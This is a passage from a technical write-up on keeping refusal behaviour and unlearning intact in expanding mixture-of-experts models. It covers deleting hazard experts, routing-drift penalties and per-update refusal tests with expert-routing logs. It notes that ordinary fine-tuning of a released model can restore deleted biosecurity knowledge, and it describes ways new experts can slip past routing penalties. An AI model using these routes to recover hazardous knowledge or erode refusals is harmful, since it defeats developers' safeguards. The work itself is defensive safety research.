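Later learning can restore much of the deleted knowledge. Jin and colleagues took the model that had gone through deletion and cleanup and fine-tuned it on data without life science material. Its score rose from 32.4 to 63.0, which brought its margin above chance to 65 percent of the original model's. The training data taught it no biology, so the knowledge must have survived in the remaining weights. Anyone who downloads the public model could fine-tune it in the same way, and adding biology texts would probably restore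 more.

The last row shows that it is better for a developer to fine-tune the model before deleting the new experts. While those experts are in place, the router keeps sending hazardous text to them, so deleting them afterwards removes most of the changes that revive the knowledge. The final score is 42.8. A developer who updates a model repeatedly could keep a private copy that includes the removable experts, train that copy each time, and delete the experts only from the released version. Jin and colleagues tested one such round of fine-tuning.

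Adding experts would complicate this defence. A new medical expert might receive some of the text about pathogens that would otherwise go to the removable experts, learn some of the same material, and stay in the public model. The developer would have to repeat the hazard test, and perhaps the relocation, after every expansion.

REX also covers only subjects for which a developer can collect hazardous text. Jin and colleagues used biosecurity and cybersecurity. Kim and colleagues found fine-tuned models especially likely to comply with requests involving fraud and privacy violations. These depend mostly on general skills such as writing persuasive messages, so it is hard to see which experts a developer would delete.

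### A drift penalty on an enlarged layer

Kim and colleagues' penalty on routing drift compares a model's old and new routing weights on harmful requests. After an expansion, the new list of weights is longer because it includes the added experts. The natural fix is to add zeros for those experts to the old list *p*. These zeros contribute nothing to the divergence, so the sum still runs only over the old experts.

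If the old experts' scores haven't changed, the new experts simply take a share *w* of the total weight and every old expert keeps a fraction 1 − *w* of what it had. The divergence is then

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i \in \text{old}} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p_i(1-w)} = -\log(1-w)$$

which is minus the logarithm of the weight left to the old experts. The direction of the comparison matters. Measured from the new weights to the old ones, the divergence would be infinite, because the new experts have some weight now and had none before. Leaving the new experts out and rescaling the old weights to add up to 1 would give a divergence of 0, and the penalty would miss the displacement entirely.

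In the four-expert layer, where A has a score of 2.0 and B has 1.6, adding experts E and F, with scores of 2.3 and 2.1, gives them 0.51 of the weight over all six experts and produces a drift of 0.71. The table compares this with milder cases and also gives the drift at a temperature of 0.1.

| New experts and their scores | Old experts that still run | Weight taken by new experts | Drift | Drift at temperature 0.1 |
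|---|---|---|---|---|
| E at 1.5 | A and B | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.007 |
| E at 2.3 | A | 0.36 | 0.45 | 3.03 |
| E at 2.3, F at 2.1 | none | 0.51 | 0.71 | 3.15 |

Without the temperature, the penalty is poorly targeted. In the first row, the drift is 0.23 even though the same two experts run as before, with the same weights if the model rescales the selected weights. In a real model, replacing every selected expert can produce less drift than that. The four experts that run in gpt-oss-20b have nearly equal weights and hold only 15 percent of the total, so four new experts that scored just above them would take every place with about 14 percent of the weight, for a drift of about 0.15. A low temperature helps because it makes the penalty depend mostly on the highest scores.

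REX's routing penalty targets displacement more directly. It applies unless a new expert scores at least 0.1 below the cut-off. Jin and colleagues use it on general text, but a developer could use it on harmful requests instead. The penalty would be 0 in the first row of the table and 0.8 in the other two. However, it compares only new experts with the current cut-off, so it would not respond if one old expert displaced another. The drift penalty would, which is a reason to use both.

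Either penalty would make new experts less likely to displace old ones on the requests in its training set. Kim and colleagues used 100 requests and only the last token of each. That covers the start of the model's answer, but a new expert could still take over a few tokens later. One hundred requests are also few compared with the 2,048 entries in an OLMoE router vector, so training could give a new expert a vector that scores low on those requests but high on other harmful ones. The set should therefore include many phrasings of requests on every subject that the new experts cover.

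The penalty takes little compute, so its main drawback is probably a less useful new expert. How much less useful depends on how well the router can tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject. If it can't, keeping a new chemistry expert away from dangerous chemistry questions will also keep it away from ordinary ones, and the expert will hardly run. Zhang and colleagues' seven matched pairs are too few to show whether routers can make this distinction.

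A penalty on routing also can't stop new experts that run alongside the old layer from cancelling its output, because the old layer's routing need not change. For both reasons, it may be better to include refusals in the new experts' training data and let them run on harmful requests. The developer can then use a weaker penalty as a second safeguard.

Researchers in continual learning already train for stable routing, but to reduce forgetting on tasks rather than to preserve safety. *CP-MoE* (2026) uses temporary experts to judge which existing experts suit a new task, protects important parameters in those experts, and trains the router to send inputs to experts with matching representations. A version aimed at safety would need harmful requests in the data it uses to decide what to protect.

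### Checks after each update

No defence here is reliable enough to replace testing, and the model has to be tested after every update because safety losses can build up slowly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) takes a similar approach, measuring how often harmful requests succeed after each stage of training on mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. An expanding mixture-of-experts model needs the same routine with some additions.

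**Refusal tests by topic.** The developer should run a separate set of harmful requests for each subject that the new experts cover, and for a few that they don't. Detecting a fall in refusals from 95 to 85 percent takes about 140 requests per topic before the update and 140 after it, for an 80 percent chance of detection at the usual 5 percent significance level. Using the same requests both times would reduce that number. The developer should also ask harmless questions on the same topics, since a model that gives garbled answers to everything may look safe. Meng and colleagues' judge sorts answers into refusal, compliance and unclear, and a rise in unclear answers suggests that the refusal rate can't be trusted.

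The developer can **log which experts harmful requests reach** by recording the experts that run in every layer, and their weights, for the last token of each request and the first few tokens of the answer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B that is only 384 experts per token. The log should show how much weight goes to new experts, how often each known refusal-linked expert still runs, and how far its score is above the cut-off. A shrinking margin is an early warning that the next expansion may displace an expert that still runs. The log should show the worst layer and topic as well as the average. The same log for harmless requests would show whether the shift is particular to harmful ones.

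**The model can be rerun with the new experts switched off** by setting their scores to minus infinity before selection, which makes the router choose among the old ones. In the two settings where Jin and colleagues compared this with deleting the new experts, the hazard scores differed by less than half a point, so it is a good substitute for deletion. If refusals return in the rerun, the new experts caused the loss; otherwise, the cause is more likely something else that the update trained.

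The log and the rerun are more informative together:

| Weight on new experts for harmful requests | Refusals with new experts off | Likely cause of the lost refusals |
|---|---|---|
| High | Return | New experts displace or dilute the refusing ones |
| Low | Return | New experts push against refusal, or change routing in later layers |
| High or low | Stay low, and routing among old experts has changed | Changes to attention or other shared parts have moved requests to different old experts |
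| High or low | Stay low, and routing among old experts is as before | The old experts' weights or inputs have changed |

The remedy depends on the row. In the first, the developer can lower the new experts' scores on harmful requests or train those experts to refuse. In the second, only training the new experts is likely to help. In the last, no adjustment to routing will bring the refusals back. The rerun can mislead if an update both adds experts and retrains the old ones, because switching the new experts off may then leave the model unable to answer anything properly. The rerun should therefore include the harmless questions too.
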